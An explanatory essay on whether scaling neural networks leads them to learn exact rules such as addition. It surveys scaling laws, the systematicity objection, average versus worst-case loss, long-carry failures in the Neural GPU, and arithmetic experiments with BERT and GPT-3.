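# Scaling neural networks as a route to learning exact rules

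## Learning a rule, and what it means to scale a network

Adding two whole numbers is a task with a complete rule. You write one number under the other and work from right to left. In each column, you add the two digits and any carry from the previous column, write down the last digit of the sum, and carry a one to the left if the sum is ten or more. This short procedure works for numbers of any length. An algorithmic task is one like this, where a finite procedure determines the correct answer for every valid input. Other examples are multiplying numbers and checking whether the brackets in an expression match.

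A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values from examples, such as "47 + 85" paired with "132", without giving the network the procedure. The open question is whether larger networks and more examples lead to exact learning, where the network is right on every valid input, or only to fewer mistakes. Researchers have studied this question using addition more than almost any other task. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) calls arithmetic the "canonical testbed for algorithmic learning".

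The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test problems on which the whole answer is right. Some studies use a more lenient score. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), which compares six network designs, scores addition token by token and supplies the correct earlier digits each time, so an early error cannot cause later ones. The difference matters for long numbers, because a 21-digit answer with one wrong digit scores about 95% by digits and zero by exact match.

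A score also depends on where the test problems come from. Test inputs are in-distribution if researchers draw them in the same way as the training inputs, for instance as new pairs of numbers with the same range of lengths. Length generalization is a harder test that uses inputs longer than any in training. It is a good test of whether a network has learned a rule for addition, because the schoolbook method needs no new steps for longer numbers. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) measure the length of an addition problem by the number of digits in its longer operand. In one set-up, they train a small network on problems of up to 16 digits and test it on longer ones. They score it by exact match on 1,024 test problems and repeat the training from five seeds, the random starting points of a run, because identical set-ups can produce different results.

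### How a transformer produces an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the text, and another operation then transforms the result at each position separately. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one output token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so writing a 21-digit sum with one token per digit takes 21 passes.

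This left-to-right order is poorly suited to addition, because carries travel from right to left. The model has to produce the leading digit first, but that digit can depend on the last column. For example, 999,998 + 1 begins with a 9, while 999,999 + 1 begins with a 1. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by using a format from earlier work that writes both operands and the sum backwards.

A model can also write out its steps (a chain of thought), working through the columns in text before it gives the final answer. A single pass can do only a limited number of operations in sequence, because the number of layers does not grow with the problem. Written steps can get around this limit because later passes can read them.

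### What grows, and what the loss measures

Scaling a network means increasing its parameters, training data or compute while keeping the method the same. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, and it grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of data (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens in the text.

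The loss falls with scale along a remarkably regular curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic scaling law as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is model size, data or compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no increase in $C$ removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives $\log(L - L_\infty) = \log A - \alpha \log C$, a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

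The exponent is small in many experiments with language models, so reducing the loss takes a large increase in compute. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, uses a version of the power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.048. On that curve, a thousand times the compute of GPT-3 would reduce the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute.

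A common refinement separates parameters from data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives it in the form known as Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of data and $E$ the floor. If $N$ grows and $D$ does not, the data term stays fixed and soon dominates, so developers increase both. These formulas are less firmly established than the word "law" suggests. Lavie and colleagues point out that the exponents can change with how researchers process the data, and that the power-law form itself may partly come from fitting too rigid a curve.

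None of this shows whether a model has learned a rule, because the loss is an average over all the training text. Gwern gives the example of a model that picks "he" or "she" at random after the name Janelle. Any human reader would notice the mistakes, but always getting the pronoun right would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Sums make up a small part of ordinary text, so a model could master addition, or fail to, with almost no effect on the loss curve. The problem is milder in a training set made only of sums, but rare kinds of sum still count for little in the average.

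*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) bases its case on the gap between statistical and exact learning. Statistical learning aims for few errors on average over inputs from a given distribution. Exact learning requires a correct answer on every input, so success at statistical learning does not guarantee it.

The reverse inference also fails, since a loss that never quite reaches its floor is not evidence against a rule. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 90% has a loss above zero, but it gets every sum right if it always outputs the most probable digit.

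### The argument for scaling

The case for scaling starts from the premise that networks learn the easy solution when it works. Gwern describes a large network as a vast collection of sub-models, and says the ones that memorize examples or pick up superficial features form fastest. For a small dataset, they may also take the least space. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need.

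A table of memorized sums has to grow with the data, while the schoolbook rule for addition still fits in a few lines. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. A full table of sums for the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers takes about 8.5 million bits, which would fill about 2.4 million parameters. The same table would need about 38 billion parameters for five-digit numbers and more than $10^{20}$ for ten-digit numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a capacity of only about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own family of transformers, which would make every table need more than four times as many parameters. At either capacity, the table soon becomes too large to store as the numbers get longer.

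Gwern argues that at some point the simplest sub-model that predicts the data "just is arithmetic". He expects that the change may be abrupt, a kind of phase transition after enough examples and updates. A larger network also helps because it contains more candidate sub-models, so one of them is more likely to solve the problem. The many sub-models that merely overfit their examples average out, which leaves a preference for simple solutions.

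The strong scaling hypothesis extends this from arithmetic to intelligence in general. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, larger networks will develop more sophisticated behavior because that is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once. Gwern contrasts it with a weaker view, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, although each piece can then be scaled up.

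The argument also addresses the worry about averages. Once a model has learned spelling, vocabulary and common phrases, avoiding most of its remaining errors takes logic or knowledge of the world. Fixing each error improves its predictions by only a tiny fraction of a bit, but little else is left to improve. A model that predicted text perfectly would also have to do the arithmetic in it correctly.

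The strength of this argument depends on a few things it leaves open. The pressure against memorizing comes from data outgrowing the network's capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* reports that models memorize until they are full and only then begin to generalize, so adding parameters without adding data should reduce that pressure. The network also never needs the full table of sums, because the training set is only a sample of them. Most important, the network could learn a shortcut instead of memorizing or following the rule. For example, a procedure that handles carries across a few columns and ignores longer chains needs far less capacity than a table and agrees with the rule on most sums. Varied data increase the capacity a table needs, but they rule out a shortcut only if they contain enough of the cases where it fails.

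Gwern had long found the idea that good enough prediction requires understanding logically impeccable but unconvincing, "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". He thought that the necessary text might not exist, that a model might use its whole capacity on surface facts, or that abstraction might require a different architecture. GPT-3's performance changed his mind. The model had 175 billion parameters and could do some arithmetic from a few examples in its prompt, with no special training for it.

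### The systematicity objection

The main objection dates from the 1980s, when a number of cognitive scientists, the connectionists, proposed networks of simple connected units as models of the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought this could not work. Their paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) starts from the observation that some abilities come together. Anyone who knows English and can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might understand only one of the two sentences, since one can learn any page of a phrase book without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts, and that mental processes operate on that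 structure. They argue that networks without such structure give no reason to expect systematicity.

They also have an argument about size, although they put less weight on it. A person's knowledge of addition covers an unlimited number of sums. People make mistakes with long ones but do better with pencil and paper, which suggests that they lacked memory rather than knowledge. A Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, also separates program from memory, so one can add tape without changing the program. Adding units to a network, however, changes its connections and therefore its computation. If that is right, enlarging a network does more than add memory, and training has to find the rule again. The argument is weaker for today's models because writing out steps gives a transformer more room to work in without changing its parameters.

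Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about the human mind, and they accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols and rules. This leaves connectionists with a dilemma, which McLaughlin (2009) restates in *Systematicity redux*: either they fail to explain systematic thought, or they explain it by building the architecture they hoped to replace. The dilemma doesn't matter to someone who only wants a network that adds correctly, and who would welcome symbolic machinery inside the network if training produced it.

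The success of deep learning has weakened the broadest form of the objection. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that connectionism treats learning as a sort of statistical modeling, and Rothschild (2026) replies in *The New Associationism* that such modeling has turned out to be very powerful. His reply concerns power, which is separate from exactness, and he leaves room for debate about how systematic the resulting models are.

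The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the objection more specific by focusing on rules that hold for every value of a variable, such as "the output equals the input". In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) asks what the output for 7 should be if 2 gives 2, 4 gives 4, 6 gives 6 and 8 gives 8. Most people would answer 7. But a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits the examples equally well, and it gives 6. The answer therefore depends on which rule the learner is biased toward.

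In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus describes training a small network of a common kind to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only numbers that end in 0. Given 1111, it generally returned 1110. The training method, backpropagation, changes each connection by an amount proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit was always at 0, so its connections never changed, and the last output unit had only ever had 0 as its target. Training therefore could not teach the network to treat all four columns alike. Marcus considers the answer a legitimate induction from the examples, not a malfunction. He does not claim that networks cannot represent the copying rule, since the right connection weights would do it.

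Adding hidden units would not have helped, because the derivation does not depend on their number, but adding a few odd numbers to the training set would have closed this particular gap. Advocates of scaling expect broad enough data to leave few gaps that matter, while Marcus argues that a rule about every value always covers values outside the training set. His proof does not transfer directly to transformers, which apply the same weights at every position and so have some of the uniformity that his network lacked. He also concedes that any finite machine has a largest input it can handle, so a limited range alone cannot count against a network.

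Marcus has since made the same complaint about language models. In *Math is hard*, he argues that a calculator contains a procedure for multiplication, whereas a language model generalizes by similarity and does best on problems close to its training examples. If he is right, accuracy should keep falling with distance from the training data, no matter how large the model is. On Gwern's account, accuracy should stop falling with distance once a model has enough data and compute.

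## How a near-perfect score can hide a missing rule

A test can help decide between these two accounts only if a network that follows the rule scores differently from one that relies on a shortcut. Many tests do not meet this condition, because some shortcuts fail so rarely that a random test is unlikely to include a single failure. György and colleagues state the problem mathematically, and their results hold for learners of any size.

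### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let $\ell(x,\theta)$ be the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$. Under exact-match scoring, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Statistical learning tries to make the average loss small:

$$L_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\,[\ell(x,\theta)]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution that the inputs come from, so $L_\rho$ is simply the error rate on random inputs. Exact learning tries to make the worst-case loss small:

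$$L^*(\theta) = \sup_{x}\,\ell(x,\theta)$$

The symbol $\sup$ stands for the largest value over all valid inputs. A network that fails on one input in a trillion has an average loss of $10^{-12}$ on uniformly random inputs, but its worst-case loss is 1.

The two quantities are connected, because the worst-case loss equals the average loss on the worst possible distribution of inputs:

$$\sup_{\rho} L_\rho(\theta) = L^*(\theta)$$

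The average loss under any distribution of inputs can't exceed $L^*$, the largest loss on any single input, and a distribution that always picks the worst input reaches $L^*$. Being right on every input is therefore the same as doing well under every distribution, but a benchmark tests only one.

György and colleagues think that because developers of general-purpose systems cannot know what users will ask, they want exact learning, even if they don't call it that. Developers find a benchmark where the model does badly, add similar data, retrain, and find another weak benchmark. The paper treats this cycle as a symptom of pursuing an exact goal with statistical methods.

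Statistical learning is much easier to guarantee than exact learning. Consider a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and answers yes if the sum reaches a threshold. If there are $d$ inputs and some linear classifier labeled the $n$ training examples, then with high probability any linear classifier that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most roughly $d \log n / n$. This holds for every distribution, as long as the training and test inputs both come from it. The classifier may still be wrong on inputs too rare to appear in training, but these are also rare in the test, so they barely affect the error rate.

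### How many random examples it takes

A model can score almost perfectly on random examples without learning the exact rule. Suppose the task is to decide whether the first of two random 20-bit integers (each between 0 and 1,048,575) is at least as large as the second, but the model has learned to check whether it is strictly larger. A linear classifier can express either rule, and the answer is yes for about half of all pairs under either one. The model is wrong only on ties, which make up one pair in 1,048,576, so it scores 99.9999% on random pairs.

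The central theorem of György and colleagues gives a lower bound on the data a learner needs to tell such rules apart. Let $p$ be the probability that two candidate rules disagree on a random input. With fewer than $1/(2p)$ random training examples, any learner has at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules when that rule is the correct one. Which rule this is can depend on the learner. For the 20-bit comparison, $1/(2p)$ is 524,288.

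The proof is short. Suppose the training set happens to contain no ties. The labels are then the same under both rules, so the learner receives the same data and returns the same model in both cases. That model can match at most one of the rules. The two failure probabilities, one for each rule, must therefore add up to at least the probability of a training set without ties:

$$P(\text{fail on rule 1}) + P(\text{fail on rule 2}) \;\geq\; (1-p)^n \;\geq\; 1 - np$$

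If $n$ is below $1/(2p)$, the right-hand side is more than one half, so at least one failure probability is more than one quarter. With more candidate rules, the same argument applies to the two that disagree least often.

This argument does not depend on the number of parameters. If the data do not distinguish two rules, a larger network can do so only if it has a built-in preference for the right one. More data does help, but the more rarely the rules disagree, the more data the network needs. For 64-bit integers, the threshold rises from about half a million examples to $2^{63}$, or roughly nine billion billion.

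These numbers make the theorem look more discouraging than it is, because it assumes random examples. A teacher who knows the rule can deliberately include a tie in the training set, and a single tie would show which of the two rules is correct.

The theorem also allows a learner to succeed by luck. A program that ignores its data and always returns "at least as large" never fails when that is the right rule. To exclude such cases, György and colleagues extend the result to symmetric learners, which lack certain built-in preferences. A learner has label symmetry if swapping yes and no throughout the training data swaps them in its predictions. It has variable symmetry if reordering the input positions in the same way in every training and test example leaves its predictions unchanged. Ordinary fully connected networks have both symmetries when gradient descent trains them from the usual random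 starting points.

These symmetries turn one comparison rule into the other. Swapping the two numbers in "at least as large" and exchanging yes with no gives "strictly larger". A learner with both symmetries therefore fails equally often on the two rules. Since it fails on one of them with probability at least 1/4, it fails on each rule with at least that probability.

A transformer lacks variable symmetry, but before training it treats all tokens alike. Exchanging every 0 and 1 reverses the order of the numbers, which has the same effect on the comparison as swapping the two numbers, so a similar bound applies to training from a random start. A language model already trained on ordinary text no longer treats 0 and 1 alike, so the extended theorem does not directly limit what it can learn from further examples.

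György and colleagues regard this result as a precise version of one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments, that a general-purpose learner without built-in structure will have trouble generalizing systematically. The result applies to any symmetric learner, including ones that are not neural networks.

### Long carries in addition

In addition problems, the counterpart to a tie is a column whose two digits sum to exactly 9. It passes on a carry from the right but does not start one. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9, while 45 sum to ten or more and so start a carry. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) treats these two cases as separate sub-tasks and points out that a network has to resolve consecutive columns that sum to 9 from right to left.

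In a random sum, a carry therefore starts in a given column with probability 0.45 and passes through $k$ further columns with probability $0.1^k$. A sum of two 20-digit numbers has $20-k$ columns where such a carry could start, so the expected number per sum is

$$(20-k) \times 0.45 \times 10^{-k}$$

For $k = 6$ this is about 6 in a million. The table applies the formula to imaginary networks that add perfectly except when a carry has to travel too far. The last column gives the theorem's threshold for telling each shortcut from real addition. The proof works for any kind of answer, not only yes or no.

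| Furthest a carry can travel | Wrong answers on random 20-digit sums | Exact-match accuracy | Threshold in random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 further column | 1 in 13 | 92% | 6 |
| 2 further columns | 1 in 130 | 99.2% | 65 |
| 5 further columns | 1 in 160,000 | 99.9994% | 79,000 |
| 9 further columns | 1 in 2.2 billion | 99.99999996% | 1.1 billion |

A network that can pass a carry through at most five further columns has not learned the schoolbook rule for addition, but a test of 1,024 random 20-digit sums has less than a 1% chance of including any sum that it gets wrong.

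Real networks make this kind of mistake. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes transformers with two or three layers trained on problems of 5 to 15 digits. Early models failed on long carries, and the researchers then added more of these cases to the training data. Many of the later models were more than 99.999% accurate and could solve sums such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448, where a carry from the last column passes through all nine others. Solving such sums is better evidence of a rule than the accuracy figure, because a network that carries through only five further columns would also exceed 99.999% on random sums of this length.

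### What an error-free test shows

A network that makes no errors on a test may still have a small error rate. If it errs on a fraction $p$ of inputs, it gets $n$ random test problems right with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This probability falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So if a network gets all $n$ problems right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

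By this rule, a perfect score on 1,024 problems, the number that Cai and colleagues use, shows only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a mistake. The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test problems. Three million random pairs would probably include a few ties, but three million random 20-digit sums would almost certainly not include a carry that continues through ten or more further columns.

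### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU, a network design that predates the transformer, became a well-known example of this problem. It writes the whole input into a grid of numbers, then repeatedly updates each cell by combining it with its neighbors, using the same weights everywhere. The number of updates equals the length of the input, so longer problems get more computation.

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained the Neural GPU on binary addition and multiplication with numbers of up to 20 bits. They then tested it by exact match on numbers of up to 2,000 bits and found no errors. A more conventional recurrent network with attention, trained for comparison, solved 73% of additions at 25 bits and none at 100. By the usual standard of length generalization, the Neural GPU had learned to add and multiply.

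A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested the design on inputs that random sampling rarely produces. Their models solved more than 99% of random problems much longer than those in training, including 100-digit ones. But the binary addition models typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 steps, and most decimal models became unreliable after about 6. These limits are close to the longest carries a large random sample would contain. In binary, a carry continues through each further column with probability 1/2, so the chance of a 20-step carry from a given column is roughly one in a million.

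Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit but did not remove it. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than 20. The resulting models usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30.

One model multiplied random pairs of 100-digit numbers with an error rate below 1% and could multiply 2 by 2, but it gave a wrong answer when 99 zeros preceded each 2. Another model failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits padded in this way. Models trained with different seeds failed on different padded examples, so averaging several models removed those errors. Averaging did not help with long carries, where all the models failed.

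These results also weaken one possible reply to Marcus, that a network can learn the full rule if it shares weights across positions. The Neural GPU uses the same weights in every column, and this made it far better at long inputs than its rivals, but it still did not learn the full rule.

Price and colleagues found that size helped. They ran about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks and counted how many runs scored above 99% on longer test inputs. For the standard design, the share rose from 41% with 24 filters (a measure of the network's width) to 53% with 128, and stayed at 53% with 256. For decimal multiplication, they needed both a large model and a careful training sequence that began with binary numbers. The comparison measured overall success on longer inputs, so it doesn't show whether larger models can also carry digits across more places.

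How far a model could carry depended heavily on its seed. The researchers trained a decimal addition model from 1,121 seeds and recorded the carry length at which each model began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the models, this was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. By rough extrapolation, the researchers estimated that finding a model that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

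### A perfect score on one distribution

The Neural GPU failed on inputs that were rare in its training distribution. A network can also fail on ordinary-looking problems if they were generated differently from its training problems. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied this with BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once. Each problem contained some facts, some if-then rules and a statement, such as "Alice is happy". The model had to say whether the statement followed from the facts and rules, which took up to six steps of reasoning.

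They first set BERT's parameters by hand, and the resulting network solved every problem of up to ten steps, which showed that BERT was large enough for the task. They then trained BERT on examples they generated in two ways. One method was to pick facts and rules at random and work out which statements were true. The other was to decide at random which statements were true and then pick facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce every possible problem, and the correct reasoning is the same for both.

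A model trained on the first kind of data scored between 95.5% and 99.9% on new problems of that kind, depending on the number of steps. On the second kind, it scored 99.3% on two-step problems but only 57.3% on six-step problems, not much better than guessing. A model trained on the second kind scored at least 99% on that kind but as low as 53.0% on the first. A model trained on both kinds scored high on both, but only 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly altered version of the second kind.

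Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to statistical features, which are properties of a problem that predict the answer without any reasoning. One such feature is the number of rules, because a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules to derive it from. In one sample of problems with 80 rules, 92.7% had the answer "true". When they balanced the training data so that the number of rules mostly stopped predicting the answer, accuracy on six-step problems of the other kind rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

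Removing all such features would take a very large amount of data. To balance the data for just one combination of three features, the researchers would have needed to generate at least 55 times as many examples. They argue that countless such features exist, some too complicated for a person to describe, and that these features come from logic itself, not from careless data collection.

The network in this experiment had enough capacity to represent the exact solution, but training did not find it. György and colleagues also cite a result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the BERT researchers, in which a transformer started with parameters that solved such problems exactly and lost that solution during training. Still, the main experiment used one size of network and 560,000 examples per method, so it cannot show what a much larger network with more varied data would learn. The in-distribution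 scores were also a warning sign, because the model never quite reached 100% on the harder problems.

György and colleagues later repeated the test with a different transformer that wrote out its reasoning steps. After training on the first kind of data, it scored 100% on that kind and 99.9% on the other. This is a large improvement, but the model still had not learned the task exactly, despite its perfect score on the first kind.

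### What researchers count as solved

Studies of algorithmic tasks often count a task as solved at a score below 100%. According to Papazov and colleagues, earlier papers on length generalization in transformers used a threshold of 95% exact-match accuracy. Price and colleagues used 99%. Kaiser and Sutskever applied a threshold during training, moving on to longer numbers once the network got, for example, more than 90% of the current length right.

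A network can pass any of these cutoffs for addition with a very crude shortcut. On random 20-digit sums, it scores above 90% if it can carry through one further column, and above 99% if it can carry through two. Longer numbers have more places for a long carry, but even on random 100-digit sums, a network that carries through two further columns would score about 96%. A 95% cutoff makes sense for comparing training methods, but passing it doesn't show that a network has learned to add.

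Choosing the best of many runs can also make a score misleading. Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 models for each result, with different settings and seeds, and reported the best. Usually only a few worked without error at 2,000 bits, though many did at 40 or even 200. Reporting the best run is a fair way to show whether a network can learn the task at all, but it reveals little about what a typical run learns. The best run may also have passed by luck. If 729 models each got 5% of problems wrong, about four would still be expected to pass a 100-problem test without an error. Testing the chosen model again on new problems would expose most of these lucky passes.

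Some tests also use very few problems at each length. Papazov and colleagues use ten random pairs in their basic test, and a model that fails on one problem in 15 would pass such a test about half the time. Their model must also perform every step of a long written calculation correctly, which makes the test stricter, but the ten pairs are still random.

They therefore add a second test with repeated digits, such as 777…7 + 444…4. For each length they try every pair of digits, which gives 4 problems in binary and 100 in decimal. All nine of their main training runs for binary addition passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but only five passed the repeated-digit test. In another run, the model passed the random test at 5,000 digits when it could handle repeated digits only up to 526 digits, and it needed further training to close the gap. By the stricter standard, they put the Neural GPU's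 limit at no more than 20 bits for addition and 8 for multiplication, compared with 2,000 for both on random inputs.

Repeated digits are a useful remedy because they produce long uniform stretches that random numbers almost never contain. But if every column has the same two digits, either every column starts its own carry or no carry ever appears. No carry has to pass through a column that sums to 9, so a network that computed each carry from only the previous column would get all 100 decimal problems right. Changing one digit, as in 999…9 + 000…1, makes a carry pass through such columns, so a good test of addition needs both kinds of problem.

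Even testing every input up to some length would not show whether a network is right on longer ones. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) proves for one class of step-by-step learners that a learner can be right on all inputs up to a given size and still have a "twin" that gives the same answers on those inputs but a different answer on a larger one. A learner with spare memory has more room for such a twin, so it needs longer examples to determine the rule. This suggests a drawback of larger networks, since added capacity also allows more wrong rules that fit the data.

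Papazov and colleagues constructed wrong rules of this kind. Their correct program for binary addition has 11 internal states. They built another with 14 states that behaves identically on every problem within the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. Several of their networks were large enough to learn the faulty version, yet in five of six set-ups, training produced a network that passed the repeated-digit test at 5,000 digits. So training can favor the rule that generalizes even when a faulty rule fits the training data equally well, and Gwern's argument depends on this. The researchers do not know why training has this preference or how reliable it is. They also prove that, for step-by-step programs of this general type, no procedure can always calculate a sufficient test length.

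### Objections to the exact standard

György and colleagues consider the objection that exactness is too hard to verify to be a useful goal. Checking the 20-bit comparison on every input would take about 1.1 trillion tests, and problems in ordinary language have no complete list of inputs. They reply that designing a method that learns exactly is a separate task from proving that it has done so. Researchers can also improve on random testing by drawing test inputs from several distributions, searching deliberately for failures or analyzing the network itself.

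A more basic objection is that users need good average performance, not perfection. The paper's closest version is that current methods may eventually produce systems that seem logically coherent "for all or most practical purposes". György and colleagues accept that this could happen, and even that repeatedly adding data where models fail could lead to exact learning. They reply that society is giving these systems more freedom to act, and that an unlikely mistake is still unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. They also think that stating the goal clearly would speed up progress. The argument from catastrophe is convincing for high-stakes uses, and small error rates matter more in tasks with many steps, but neither point gives someone doing a single everyday sum much reason to worry about a one-in-a-million error rate.

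A model's average score depends on the test inputs, and users do not choose theirs at random. For example, a program that checks whether a payment covers a bill should accept any payment at least as large as the bill. A model that had learned "strictly larger" instead would score 99.9999% on random pairs of 20-bit numbers, but if most customers pay the exact amount, it would reject most payments. Long carries are also more common in practice than in random sums, because people often work with numbers just below a round one. Adding a cent to $999.99, for instance, produces a carry in all five columns.

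It can be fair to demand perfection from a network even though people make mistakes in long sums. A person who knows the rule and slips can usually find the error by doing the sum again. A network that has learned the wrong rule for ties will get the same tie wrong every time, unless its output involves some randomness. People sometimes learn wrong rules too, and a teacher would not say that such a person had learned the task. György and colleagues take their standard from formal systems instead of people. Such systems already make deductions without error, and if a learner matched them, its designers would not have to decide which failures are acceptable.

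## More data and more parameters on inputs of familiar length

Testing a network on random problems can show whether more data and more parameters bring its accuracy close to 100% on problems of the same length as those in training, but it cannot establish that the network is right on every input. Small networks quickly reach nearly 100% on addition, while much larger ones have failed to do so on multiplication. Researchers disagree about whether size, data or the way the problems are written explains the difference.

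### Sudden success in addition

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. With sums in the ordinary format, accuracy leveled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. The researchers then wrote the answers backwards, so that 128 + 367 gave 594 instead of 495 and the digits followed the direction of the carries. With this format, the network went from being unable to add to getting almost every sum right somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

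The choice of examples also mattered. In a random sample of pairs of numbers below 1,000, only about one pair in 10,000 consists of two one-digit numbers. Accuracy improved when the researchers included all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers and balanced the examples by number of carries.

Lee and colleagues compare the sudden rise to a known mathematical problem, filling in a table from a few of its entries. Imagine a table with rows and columns numbered 0 to 99, in which each cell holds the sum of its row and column numbers. In symbols, the table is

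$$M = N\mathbf{1}^T + \mathbf{1}N^T$$

where $N$ is a column listing the numbers and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Mathematicians say that this table has rank 2, because it is the sum of two tables that are each just a column times a row. A table of low rank has many more entries than it needs. In an addition table, for example, any three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth. From 47 + 12 = 59, 30 + 85 = 115 and 30 + 12 = 42, it follows that 47 + 85 = 59 + 115 − 42 = 132.

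A few known entries leave most of the table undetermined. Once the number of known entries passes a threshold, which grows roughly in proportion to the table's side length, they determine nearly all the rest. For two-digit sums, the small transformer and a standard algorithm for completing such tables both began to succeed at about 1,500 examples. A sudden jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the transformer learned the schoolbook rule, since an algorithm that doesn't use digits or carries shows the same jump.

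The transformer did more than complete a table, though. Table completion fails for any number missing from the examples, because its row is empty. When the researchers left out 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers, the network trained on reversed answers still got every tested sum with the missing numbers right. Each extra digit also makes the table ten times as wide, so completing it should take about ten times as many examples. The number of examples the network needed for reversed sums changed little between 5 and 10 digits.

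Lee and colleagues ran a harder version of this test, similar to Marcus's experiment with binary numbers that all ended in 0. They removed every number with a 5 in the last place from the training data but kept 5s in other places. The network scored 66% on sums with a 5 in the last place. It had partly transferred what it learned about 5s in other columns, which Marcus's simpler network could not do, but the missing examples would not have affected someone who knew the rule.

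### Format against size

The same researchers also varied the number of parameters. A version of GPT-2 with 85 million parameters did better than the 10.6-million-parameter network on both ordinary sums and sums with written steps. They then fine-tuned (further trained) three sizes of GPT-3 on 1,000 addition examples each. The table lists the models from largest to smallest.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary answers | Reversed answers | Brief written steps | Detailed written steps |
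|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 2% | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Curie | 0% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Ada | 0% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |

Larger models did much better than smaller ones when the examples gave little help, but no better when the examples spelled out every step. The smallest model with detailed steps also did far better than the largest with ordinary answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that scale helps a network learn arithmetic but is not necessary. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a small transformer trained on calculation methods from mathematics teaching can outperform larger models on the same kind of problem.

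However, an example with detailed steps averages 281 tokens, compared with 15 for a reversed sum, so 1,000 detailed examples contain more text than 10,000 reversed ones. Reversal can also lower the accuracy of a model that has already learned the ordinary format. It reduced Davinci's subtraction accuracy from 84.8% to 66%.

### Multiplication with GPT-3

Multiplication is much harder to do in a single pass. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0. The total in column $k$ of the product is

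$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\,b_{k-i}$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column, no carry enters the first column, and missing digits count as 0. The last digit of $t_k$ is the product's digit in that column, and the digits before it form the next carry, $r_k$. In 9,999 × 9,999, the fourth column from the right contains four products of 81. With a carry of 26 from the previous column they make 350, so the digit is 0 and the next carry is 35. The carry in a sum of two numbers is never more than 1.

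Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers. These came from a list of every problem within a range of small sizes, up to three digits by three, with 10% held out for testing and another 10% for validation. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the test problems in this range, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger problems. Training on written steps produced the same pattern.

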